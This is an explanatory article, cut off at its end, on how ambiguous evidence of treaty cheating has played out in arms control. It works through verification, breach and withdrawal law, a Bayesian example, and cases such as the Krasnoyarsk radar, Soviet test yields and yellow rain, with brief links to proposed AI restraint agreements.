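# Ambiguous evidence of cheating and the collapse of arms control treaties

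## What makes evidence of treaty cheating ambiguous?

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. A party can usually cheat for a while without the others clearly seeing it, so every government has to judge from incomplete evidence whether its partners are complying. Some disagreements over whether a party has broken an agreement (compliance disputes) have ended treaties, and others have lasted for years while the treaty stayed in force. Researchers now propose agreements between states to limit the development or use of advanced AI (AI restraint agreements). The parties would have to make the same kind of judgment about data centres that governments have made about missiles and radars.

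A government that suspects cheating must decide what the other side did, whether the treaty forbids it, whether it matters, and how to respond. Treaties between Washington and Moscow give no outside authority the power to settle these questions. Each state collects and analyses its own data and reaches its own conclusion, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. A joint commission hears complaints, and most are resolved by an explanation or a change of procedure. Multilateral treaties rely more on outsiders. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) reviewed 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that bilateral treaties left inspection to the parties 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time.

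### Watching and judging

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification means using that information, along with any other evidence, to judge whether the party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes this judgment as "made at the political level", which means that ministers and presidents make it.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems, used without entering the other side's territory. The term is vague, and the American and Soviet governments both seem to have preferred it that way. In *The Faces of Verification*, Perry (1977) credits Soviet negotiators with the word "technical" and notes that neither side had officially discussed what the phrase covered. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against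 ballistic missiles, allowed each party to use these means and prohibited interference with them. It also prohibited deliberate concealment but exempted existing construction and overhaul practices, and American officials soon complained that the Soviet Union was abusing the exemption.

On-site inspections can reveal a violation or rule one out, but inspectors may also see things that the host has every right to keep secret, so states haggle over access. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so in early 1963 the United States asked for seven inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the parties signed later that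 year did not cover underground tests.

### Breach and withdrawal

Treaty law gives an injured party a remedy if it can show a material breach. Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines this as improperly repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its "object or purpose". Under this wording, the importance of the provision matters more than the size of the violation. In a bilateral treaty, a material breach entitles the other party to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

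Article 65, in the text published by the UK foreign ministry (FCDO 1980), requires a state seeking this remedy to notify the other parties of its claim and normally wait three months. If one of them objects, the parties have to seek a peaceful settlement. Under Article 45, a state may lose the right to invoke the breach if it knows the facts but carries on as if the treaty were in force.

Most arms control treaties also have an easier exit, usually a clause that lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording already appears in the 1963 test-ban text, printed that July in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) clause, reproduced in Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), also requires the departing state to give the other parties and the UN Security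 Council three months' notice, with a statement of the events. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, North Korea's departure from the NPT in 2003 was the first use of such a clause in a modern multilateral arms control agreement. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty borrows the wording almost unchanged but lengthens the notice to 12 months, during which the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI.

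Under the withdrawal clause, the departing state "decides" for itself whether it has grounds to leave. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the legal scholar Schwelb, who held that the state must decide in good faith, but it does not have to prove that anyone cheated. A government can therefore leave lawfully on suspicions that would never satisfy Article 60, and the treaty can end without anyone establishing whether cheating occurred.

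### Facts, rules and significance

Evidence of cheating can be ambiguous in several ways. The facts may be unclear. For example, a satellite might photograph a long tube on a lorry near a base where missiles are illegal, and the tube could hold a missile or a length of pipe. The meaning of the rule may also be unclear. If a treaty bans "deployed" missiles, both sides may agree that twenty missiles are sitting in a warehouse without crews but disagree about whether they count as deployed. Finally, the two sides may disagree about purpose or military significance. Both might accept that a factory built one launcher more than the treaty allows, while one side blames a counting error and the other suspects the start of a secret build-up.

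Better monitoring can help settle disputes about facts, but not disputes about what a treaty's words mean. In *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991), the game theorist Barry O'Neill used this distinction to sort the Reagan administration's accusations against the Soviet Union. The administration had alleged twelve violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association had answered each charge. O'Neill found that six of the disagreements were mainly about facts, such as the size of underground nuclear tests. Two were mainly about wording, including whether encrypting the radio signals from a missile test "impedes" verification. Two involved both facts and wording. One depended on a secret understanding between the governments. In the last case, the Krasnoyarsk radar, the administration and the association agreed that there was a violation.

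Two governments can both apply the Vienna Convention's rules for reading a treaty and each reach the interpretation it wanted. Under those rules, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and can turn to the negotiating record if the meaning stays obscure. DeSutter (2009), who had run the State Department's verification bureau, gives the example of SS-23 missiles, where it was hard to decide which state "possessed" them. She thought that even the most intrusive inspections are of little use when policymakers cannot tell whether an activity is legal.

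Significance is the hardest of these doubts to settle, because photographs can't show intentions. American negotiators long aimed to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze used this standard to defend the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. He told the Senate that he had high, though imperfect, confidence of getting some indication of any "militarily meaningful" deployment. But in 1985 the Reagan administration had declared that it would accept nothing less than strict compliance with every provision. An official who holds Nitze's standard can tolerate a violation that an official with the stricter one would not. Podvig and Woolf treat the Krasnoyarsk radar as such a case, a clear violation of doubtful military value.

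### One alarm, two honest judges

Doubt about the facts has a structure that a little probability theory brings out. Take a sensor that catches 80% of violations. When there is no violation, it still gives a false alarm 10% of the time. The sensor has just sounded one alarm, and two officials must decide what to believe. Before the alarm, one of them put the chance of cheating at 10% and the other put it at 50%. Those starting probabilities are their priors. Bayes' rule gives the probability of cheating after the alarm:

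(0.8 × prior) ÷ (0.8 × prior + 0.1 × (1 − prior))

This is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, for the trusting official and 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, for the suspicious one.

Suppose a trusting official thinks there is a 10% chance that a treaty partner is cheating, and a sensor detects 80% of cheating but also raises an alarm in 10% of innocent cases. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve cheating and produce 80 alarms, while 900 would be innocent and produce 90. Only 47% of the alarms would be correct, because innocence is so much more common than cheating.

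Both officials have reasoned correctly. The alarm is eight times more likely under cheating than under compliance, so each official has multiplied the odds of cheating by eight, one from 1:9 to 8:9 and the other from 1:1 to 8:1. Honest judges can therefore disagree over the same evidence, and one who accuses the other of bias may be wrong. A prior can rest on little evidence, but O'Neill, who sets out the same formula, stresses that it is not a prejudice when it rests on experience of the other side's aims and political culture.

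A second, independent alarm would narrow the gap between the officials, raising their estimates of the chance of cheating to 88% and 98%. But independent alarms are hard to get. If a mining blast set off the sensor the first time, another blast at the same mine may well set it off again, and the second alarm then adds little. A day with no alarm doesn't rule out cheating either, since the suspicious official should still put the chance at 18%.

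The decision to accuse also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, an official should accuse when the probability of a violation passes 50%, so only the less trusting official accuses. If a missed violation is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20% and both accuse, even though the trusting official still thinks the other side is probably innocent.

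Unlike in the example, real evidence varies in strength, and no government knows its error rates this exactly, least of all when its opponent is trying to hide. US law, as published by Justia, requires the Secretary of State, when judging whether a proposal is verifiable, to assume that the other side could use every form of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. Officials have also tended to quote only the probability of detecting a violation. O'Neill recalls an American scale from 1979 that graded verification by this probability, with 90% or more as "high confidence". A government could score 100% on that scale by alleging a violation every day, because the scale does not count false alarms.

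The observer's prior belief that the other side is cheating depends on the indicator, because the other side knows about the indicator too. O'Neill built a game in which one state chooses whether to cheat and the other chooses whether to accuse. With a poor indicator (30% of violations caught, 20% false alarms), the inspected state cheats 53% of the time, and an alarm leaves the observer 63% sure of a violation. With a better one (76% and 10%), cheating falls to 12%, but an alarm leaves the observer only 50% sure. The better indicator's alarm is more ambiguous because the observer has more reason to doubt that the other side would cheat, though the observer is still better off with it. These are illustrative numbers from a model with one decision on each side, but they undercut the demand, common in Washington in the 1980s, that good verification should leave no ambiguity.

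### After detection, what?

Good evidence of cheating may not be enough to deter it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. This argument was the core of "After Detection, What?", which he published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Negotiators were focused on catching cheats, and Iklé wanted them to study how a cheat might try to escape the penalty afterwards.

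Iklé did not expect much of the milder penalties, because international outrage fades quickly and injured governments often have other dealings with the violator that they don't want to spoil. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes the article's central distinction between military responses that restore the balance and responses that punish. If the injured state merely rebuilds what it would have had without the treaty, the violator gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught, which Iklé called "heads you lose, tails we're even". Raising the odds of detection from 50% to 90% makes this gamble less attractive, but the violator still can't lose by it. To deter cheating, a response has to leave the violator worse off, so the injured state must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

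A cheating state that values the other side's restraint loses it when the treaty collapses, and that loss is a penalty even if no one imposes another. The argument about restoration overlooks this. O'Neill's model includes such a penalty, since the inspected state prefers complying without being accused to cheating and being accused.

Ambiguity makes Iklé's problem worse. Perry thought that without an unambiguous indicator the United States might be unable to respond promptly to a suspected violation, because a democracy struggles to fund an arms build-up when the evidence is doubtful. Publishing better evidence can expose the intelligence source behind it. Roberts observes that allies may also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to agree to punishment. If a government avoided these problems by committing itself to punish every alarm, then with the sensor above and a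 10% prior, 90 of every 170 punishments would fall on a state that had not cheated. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) lists possible responses ranging from inaction through renegotiation, diplomatic pressure and sanctions to military action. The milder ones are easier to reverse after a mistake.

### The cases

Whether an accusation was right and whether the agreement survived are separate questions. The main cases ahead include every combination.

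| Dispute | Was the accusation right? | Did the agreement survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | Yes; the Soviet Union admitted it | Yes; the United States left in 2002 over missile defence |
| "Yellow rain", alleged toxin attacks in Southeast Asia (Biological Weapons Convention) | Probably not; nobody confirmed it | Yes |
| 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | Probably; Russia denied it | No; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
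| Iraq's supposed weapons (UN disarmament resolutions) | No, as to stockpiles in 2003 | No; the invasion cut inspections short |
| North Korean uranium enrichment (Agreed Framework of 1994) | Yes, as to a programme; its scale was in dispute | No |
| Chemical attacks in Syria (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Yes for several attacks, according to international investigators; the Assad government denied it | Yes |

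## Was the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, and why did the ABM Treaty survive it?

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended when the Soviet Union admitted that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, so the American allegations can be checked against what the Soviets had done. American officials were right that the radar broke the treaty. Many of them also suspected that it was part of a planned missile defence of the whole Soviet Union, and they were probably wrong about that.

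### Why the treaty restricted radars

The 1972 ABM Treaty banned each superpower from defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one defended site with at most 100 interceptors. Both governments accepted these limits because a shield on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles to get through it, and because a country that trusted its shield might be tempted to strike first.

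Interceptors need radars to find and track incoming warheads, and a large radar takes years to build. A government preparing to break out of the treaty would have to start with the radars, and its rival would see the construction in time to respond. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State George Shultz gave this explanation to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, in September 1988 and described the radar limits as a sort of insurance policy against breakout.

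Both countries also wanted radars to warn them of an attack, and a radar built for warning can resemble one built to direct a defence, so the negotiators distinguished the two by location. Article VI(b), which Nitze and Timbie quoted for Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, banned new early-warning radars "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border that faces outward detects incoming warheads but loses track of them once they pass overhead. A radar deep inside the country could track them further and help interceptors reach them. Radars for tracking satellites were exempt and could be built anywhere.

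### A half-built radar in Siberia

In July 1983, American analysts studying satellite photographs found a large phased-array radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. Radars of this type steer their beams electronically. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) put the site about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. The antennas faced north-east, across eastern Siberia.

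The analysts compared the building work with that at similar radars and estimated that construction had started two to two and a half years earlier. American satellites had apparently missed it throughout, although the receiver building was to stand 86 metres high. They still found the radar years before it could have worked, which is what the treaty's drafters had counted on.

Moscow could not deny where the radar stood or which way it faced. But a radar for tracking satellites would have been lawful in the same place, so the two governments had to argue about what this one was for.

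### Three accounts of its purpose

The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its design made this hard to believe. Older Soviet radars that tracked satellites had antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together covered the sky. The antenna at Abalakovo was tilted at 20 degrees, like those of the known early-warning radars, which suited it to watching for objects coming over the horizon. The site also filled a gap in Soviet warning coverage. Moscow's story had some truth in it. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) explains that Soviet plans gave all the new early-warning radars a second job of tracking satellites. But if a second job were enough for an exemption, Article VI(b) would have restricted almost nothing.

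The worst fear in Washington was that the radar would track warheads and direct interceptors towards them. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it in 1985 as a possible "battle manager" for a nationwide defence. Twenty senators made this case to Reagan in 1988. They wrote that the radar would have about ten times the power of each radar in the nationwide defence that the United States had planned in 1969, that it stood near many missile bases, and that its inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning. The last point was a good argument, because a government that only wanted warning would not obviously choose a site where it came later.

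The radar's design weakened the senators' case. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres for this class of radar, against about 0.1 metres or less for the radars of the Moscow missile defence. Long waves are good for detecting warheads at a distance but locate them less precisely, and high-altitude nuclear explosions can more easily blind a radar that uses them. Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that radars of this kind were also vulnerable to direct attack, and that intelligence analysts disagreed about how well they would suit a missile defence. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports that another CIA official thought the Krasnoyarsk radar could still pass tracking data to other radars, which would guide the interceptors.

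In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group from the US Congress inspect the site. The visitors found unfinished buildings with ordinary windows and no protection against nuclear blast, which would be strange for a command post in a nuclear war. Shultz later said that the visit only confirmed what Washington already knew. Washington did already know that the radar breached the treaty, but the windows were new evidence about its purpose.

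Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts, gave a third account in a 1995 book, which Michael Krepon retells in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The military wanted early warning of missiles from the north-east. Building at a lawful site such as Noril'sk, in the Arctic, would have meant working in brutal weather with no infrastructure to support construction. After a long internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site, and the space-tracking story was meant to cover for that choice.

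Soviet insiders had reason to prefer a harmless motive such as saving money. Still, their account explains why the government accepted the loss of six minutes, and it fits the rest of the record. Podvig found that the Soviet leadership approved the site in September 1979 as part of a programme of early-warning radars. Russia also still wanted early-warning radars in the area long after the treaty had ended. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that a new one had entered service in the Krasnoyarsk region.

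In January 1984, six months after the radar was discovered, photo-interpreters correctly assessed its function as early warning. The battle-management theory rested on what the radar might contribute to a nationwide defence if Moscow ever built one. The radar was weak evidence that Moscow would build such a defence, but the possibility was a reasonable worry, and Shultz could argue that any large inland radar shortened the warning of a breakout, whatever its builders intended.

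### What Moscow knew

Soviet officials privately admitted the breach long before they did so publicly. In an internal note dated 24 December, Vitaly Katayev (1986), an adviser on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the interior. He added that the Americans had heard and disputed numerous explanations about the "control of the space".

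Eleven months later, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and three other senior officials (1987) sent the leadership *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a paper on how to handle the charge. They made no such concession. They proposed a trade in which both sides would mothball their disputed radars. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

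In July 1988 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov still insisted that the station was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A month later, over lunch, he told his American counterpart, William Burns, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. Washington was right to give the public denials little weight, since Moscow had issued them while its own staff knew they were false.

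When Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, he implied that the military had misled the civilian leaders, who had needed time to learn the whole truth. This may be partly true. But Katayev's note shows that the truth had reached the party's central staff almost three years earlier, though it does not prove that Shevardnadze or Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had read the note.

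Krepon sees the radar as a possible precedent for the 9M729, the Russian missile at the centre of the later INF dispute. In both cases, he suggests, the General Staff wanted something that a treaty prohibited, and the government defended it with a weak technical explanation. He calls the comparison speculative, and the motives he gives are different. He says the Soviet Union built the radar inland to save money, but guesses that the Russian military wanted back a class of weapon that Gorbachev had bargained away. A state that breaks a rule for convenience should find it easier to back down than one that objects to the rule itself.

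### The counter-charge

Moscow responded by accusing the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States was replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with phased arrays, and the treaty restricted such radars outside national territory. Shultz replied that the treaty had accepted both sites in 1972 and allowed their modernisation. Karpov objected that none of the five radars then at the two sites had been a phased array, and said the new ones would have been legal in Connecticut but not in Greenland or England.

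The dispute over the new American radars was about the treaty's wording, so an inspection could not have resolved it. When Shevardnadze asked to send experts to Thule, Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say." The Soviet complaint had some merit. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, thought the radars were probably violations, although another member of his team defended them. The complaint did not make Krasnoyarsk lawful, but it gave Soviet diplomats something to trade and a reason to call the American position hypocritical.

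### Was it a material breach?

Reagan declared the radar a violation in 1984 but did not call it a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend the treaty. His advisers argued over whether he should, and Colin Powell's memorandum *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue* set out both sides for him in July 1988.

All the agencies agreed that the radar rule was essential to the treaty, and most thought the violation met the legal definition of a material breach. Supporters of declaring one said that if the administration could not do so in such a clear case, its successors would be helpless in less clear ones. Opponents replied that a declaration normally comes with a response, and that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. They argued that Reagan would look weak if he declared a breach and then did nothing.

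The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had taken the harder line, arguing that the Soviet Union could quickly equip the buildings as long as they stood. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed a declaration. They said that the United States had no project that the treaty prohibited, while the Soviet Union could build a national defence fairly quickly once the treaty was gone.

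Reagan compromised by having his delegation press the issue at the treaty's five-yearly review in August 1988 and ordering a study of possible responses. At the review Karpov offered to restrict the radar's beam, and then to let both countries run the station together. He also said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying it. Burns insisted on demolition, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review recounts, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. The United States announced that new strategic arms agreements were impossible while the radar stood.

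In September Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international space centre. Shultz would accept a research centre on the site, but not one that kept the radar. Soviet experts offered to dismantle the transmitter's antenna. The Americans wanted both antennas and both antenna buildings destroyed, because a surviving building would let the Soviets replace the radar sooner. Two days before he left office in January 1989, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change the finding to a "Material Breach". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his last weeks quotes the entry.

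### Why the treaty survived

Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar completely, this time without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* reported. Podvig lists the radar as dismantled after 1989.

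The dispute may have ended peacefully because the violation was a building, so the two sides could agree on what had to be removed and satellites could confirm that it was gone. Removing it would also restore the warning time that the treaty was meant to protect. The radar was unfinished, and the Soviet Union had stopped work on it in October 1987, so Washington did not have to act quickly. But all of this was already true in 1987, so it does not explain why Moscow conceded in 1989.

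Gorbachev's wish for a treaty making deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons explains more, because the Americans had made the radar's removal a condition. Shevardnadze defended the decision in parliament by saying it opened the way to a strategic arms agreement. Even so, after taking power in 1985, Gorbachev spent four years trying to get something in return for the radar before he gave it up without a concession.

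American pressure worked partly because it stopped short of withdrawal. If Reagan had left the treaty in 1988, the Soviet Union would have had no treaty to save and little reason to demolish an expensive radar. But the United States gave up little by staying, since no agency yet wanted to do anything that the treaty prohibited. Reagan's officials had tried to reinterpret the text so that they could develop and test space-based defences more freely, and the Senate had resisted them, as *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) describes. A single case cannot show which of these conditions was indispensable, though the way the treaty eventually ended suggests that the lack of any agency wanting to do what it prohibited mattered a great deal.

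During the 1990s Washington and Moscow argued over which defences against shorter-range missiles the treaty allowed. In 1993 the Pentagon judged that testing its new THAAD interceptor would not comply with the treaty as officials then interpreted it. In 1995 the United States reversed that judgment on its own and began the tests. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. He withdrew because the treaty hindered the defences he wanted against small attacks by hostile states or terrorists.

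## How have instruments and samples produced doubtful accusations?

An analyst has to infer what weapon, if any, produced a seismograph trace or a yellow smear on a leaf, and the inference can be wrong. This makes such evidence harder to use than the satellite photographs that plainly showed where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood. American officials relied on inferences of this kind when they accused the Soviet Union of testing oversized nuclear weapons and of supplying poison for attacks on villages in Laos, when they suspected Russia of a nuclear test in 1997, and when they accused China of one in 2020.

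### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet testing was a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. By then the treaty was in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", Michael Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?* on Arms Control Wonk.

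An underground explosion sends compression waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure how strongly the ground moves at distant stations, correct for distance, and express the result as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. To convert magnitude to yield, they need a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The United States knew the yields of its own tests, most of them in Nevada, but not those of Soviet tests.

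John Murphy published a formula for Nevada in 1981. Frode Ringdal and two colleagues published one in 1992 for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. With yield in kilotons, they are:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

For an explosion of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57 for the logarithm of the yield, or about 370 kilotons, which would be a flagrant violation. The Semipalatinsk formula gives (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, which would be legal.

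The difference comes from the rock beneath the two test sites. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the short-period energy that seismologists use to measure magnitude. The rock under Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits more of that energy, so distant stations record a larger magnitude for a bomb exploded there than for the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

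American analysts knew about this effect. By the 1980s the government was already subtracting a correction for geology, and the argument was about its size. A change of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%, so even small corrections mattered. In 1986 the CIA adopted a new method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by roughly a fifth.

Even a perfect correction would have left random error, and a single estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or 2. If the Soviet Union had repeatedly tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates would have come out above the limit, suggesting violations when there were none. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the whole distribution of Soviet tests and found it consistent with a country observing the 150-kiloton limit. The two governments had also agreed in the 1970s that one or two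 slight, accidental excesses a year would not count as violations, which made a violation even harder to prove.

The negotiators had foreseen the calibration problem. The 1974 protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area. This data might have dispelled suspicions of cheating, but it was due only on ratification, which those suspicions were helping to block.

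The two governments avoided this problem with the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada while a Soviet team measured its yield, and in September the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk while an American team measured it. The Americans ran a cable down a hole close to the device. As the shock wave spread through the rock it crushed the cable, and electrical pulses showed how fast the intact length was shrinking. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock, so they could calculate the yield from the speed without any assumption about the mantle.

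According to press reports, the Americans measured the Soviet explosion at about 115 kilotons and the Soviets measured it at about 122. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves. The explosion's magnitude was close to 6, so an analyst using the uncorrected Nevada formula would have estimated its yield at more than twice the legal limit.

One explosion could not calibrate every part of a large test site or prove that every earlier test had been legal. Soviet scientists helped in 1989 by publishing the yields of 96 older tests at Semipalatinsk. The treaty finally entered into force in December 1990 with a new protocol that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The Soviet Union had probably been complying, except perhaps for a small overshoot.

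### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons in South-East Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, after which people vomited, bled and died. The US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying the poison to its Laotian and Vietnamese allies. That would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans toxin weapons but does not provide for inspectors.

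Haig's physical evidence was a single sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. Chester Mirocha of the University of Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons made by common moulds, in the sample. American officials argued that the mixture and concentrations did not occur naturally in the region. Mirocha later reported the toxins in a few more samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had been attacked. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University also found them in a sample supplied by ABC News.

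Other laboratories could not repeat these results. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested about 80 samples and found no trichothecenes. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down also found none, though the British government did not disclose this until 1986. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins might have broken down in storage, or that the negative samples had come from places that were never attacked. Either could explain some of the negative results, but after so many, contamination or error in the few positive analyses became the more likely explanation.

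Almost all the yellow spots contained pollen. In 1983 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave the nest in swarms and defecate in flight. Under the microscope the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside, and they came from plants that bees in the region visit. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand in 1984 and were caught in a shower of bee droppings. Chinese scientists who investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in the 1970s had reached the same conclusion.

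Some American officials suggested that the attackers had mixed pollen into the poison to help it lodge in the lungs. The attackers would have had to collect pollen from local plants and remove its protein, and nobody found evidence that anyone had done this.

Bees explain the spots but not the illnesses. Julian Perry Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson used declassified documents in 1987 to argue that the refugees' testimony was also weak. An American government team had re-interviewed some witnesses and found that many were repeating what others had told them. In 2007, Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer re-examined the testimony together with medical records and other government files, and concluded that the evidence supported some kind of chemical or toxin attack. Meselson and Robinson rejected this conclusion, and the United States has never withdrawn the accusation.

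There is a strong case against the specific charge that aircraft sprayed trichothecenes as yellow rain. It is harder to rule out any use of chemicals against the Hmong. Experts sent by the United Nations could have narrowed the question, but they never got into Laos and had to interview refugees and collect samples elsewhere.

### A tremor under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a small event of about magnitude 3.5 near the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, where Russia has its nuclear test site. Eleven months earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site that August, and officials told reporters that Russia had probably carried out a test.

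The suspicion was reasonable while the tremor's location was uncertain. Russia was conducting experiments at the test site that it said involved no nuclear explosion, and an early estimate placed the tremor close by. Seismologists outside government then used recordings from Scandinavia and northern Russia to locate it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. They also found a second, smaller event that occurred a few hours after the first, as one would expect from an earthquake and its aftershock.

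In November the CIA accepted an outside panel's conclusion that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had no connection with the test site. The panel could not tell from the seismic data alone whether it had been an earthquake or an explosion, but the location was much easier to determine and was enough to clear Russia.

### The charge against China

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the most recent accusation of this kind on 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said that "China conducted one such yield producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020" (official text in DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he did not give a yield for the 2020 test.

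DiNanno said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves it sends through the surrounding rock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's accusation the first direct American claim that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. In 2019 the State Department had said only that China probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018.

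The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations, although the treaty is not in force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that the organisation running the network first said it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited data from a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan that put the alleged test at 09:18 GMT and its magnitude at 2.75. The same day Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, confirmed in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said that the network could identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes and above, that these events were far below that level, and that this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

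The two statements are compatible, because a network can detect a tremor without being able to identify it. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) explains that an explosion and the later collapse of its cavity can produce two jolts. Those would happen in the same place, but the coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. The distance is weak evidence against a collapse, since locations for such faint signals are rough.

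A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. This suspicion had some basis, although it doesn't show that the charge was false. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", and DiNanno brought up the Chinese test while explaining that phrase.

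#### Reading a magnitude of 2.75

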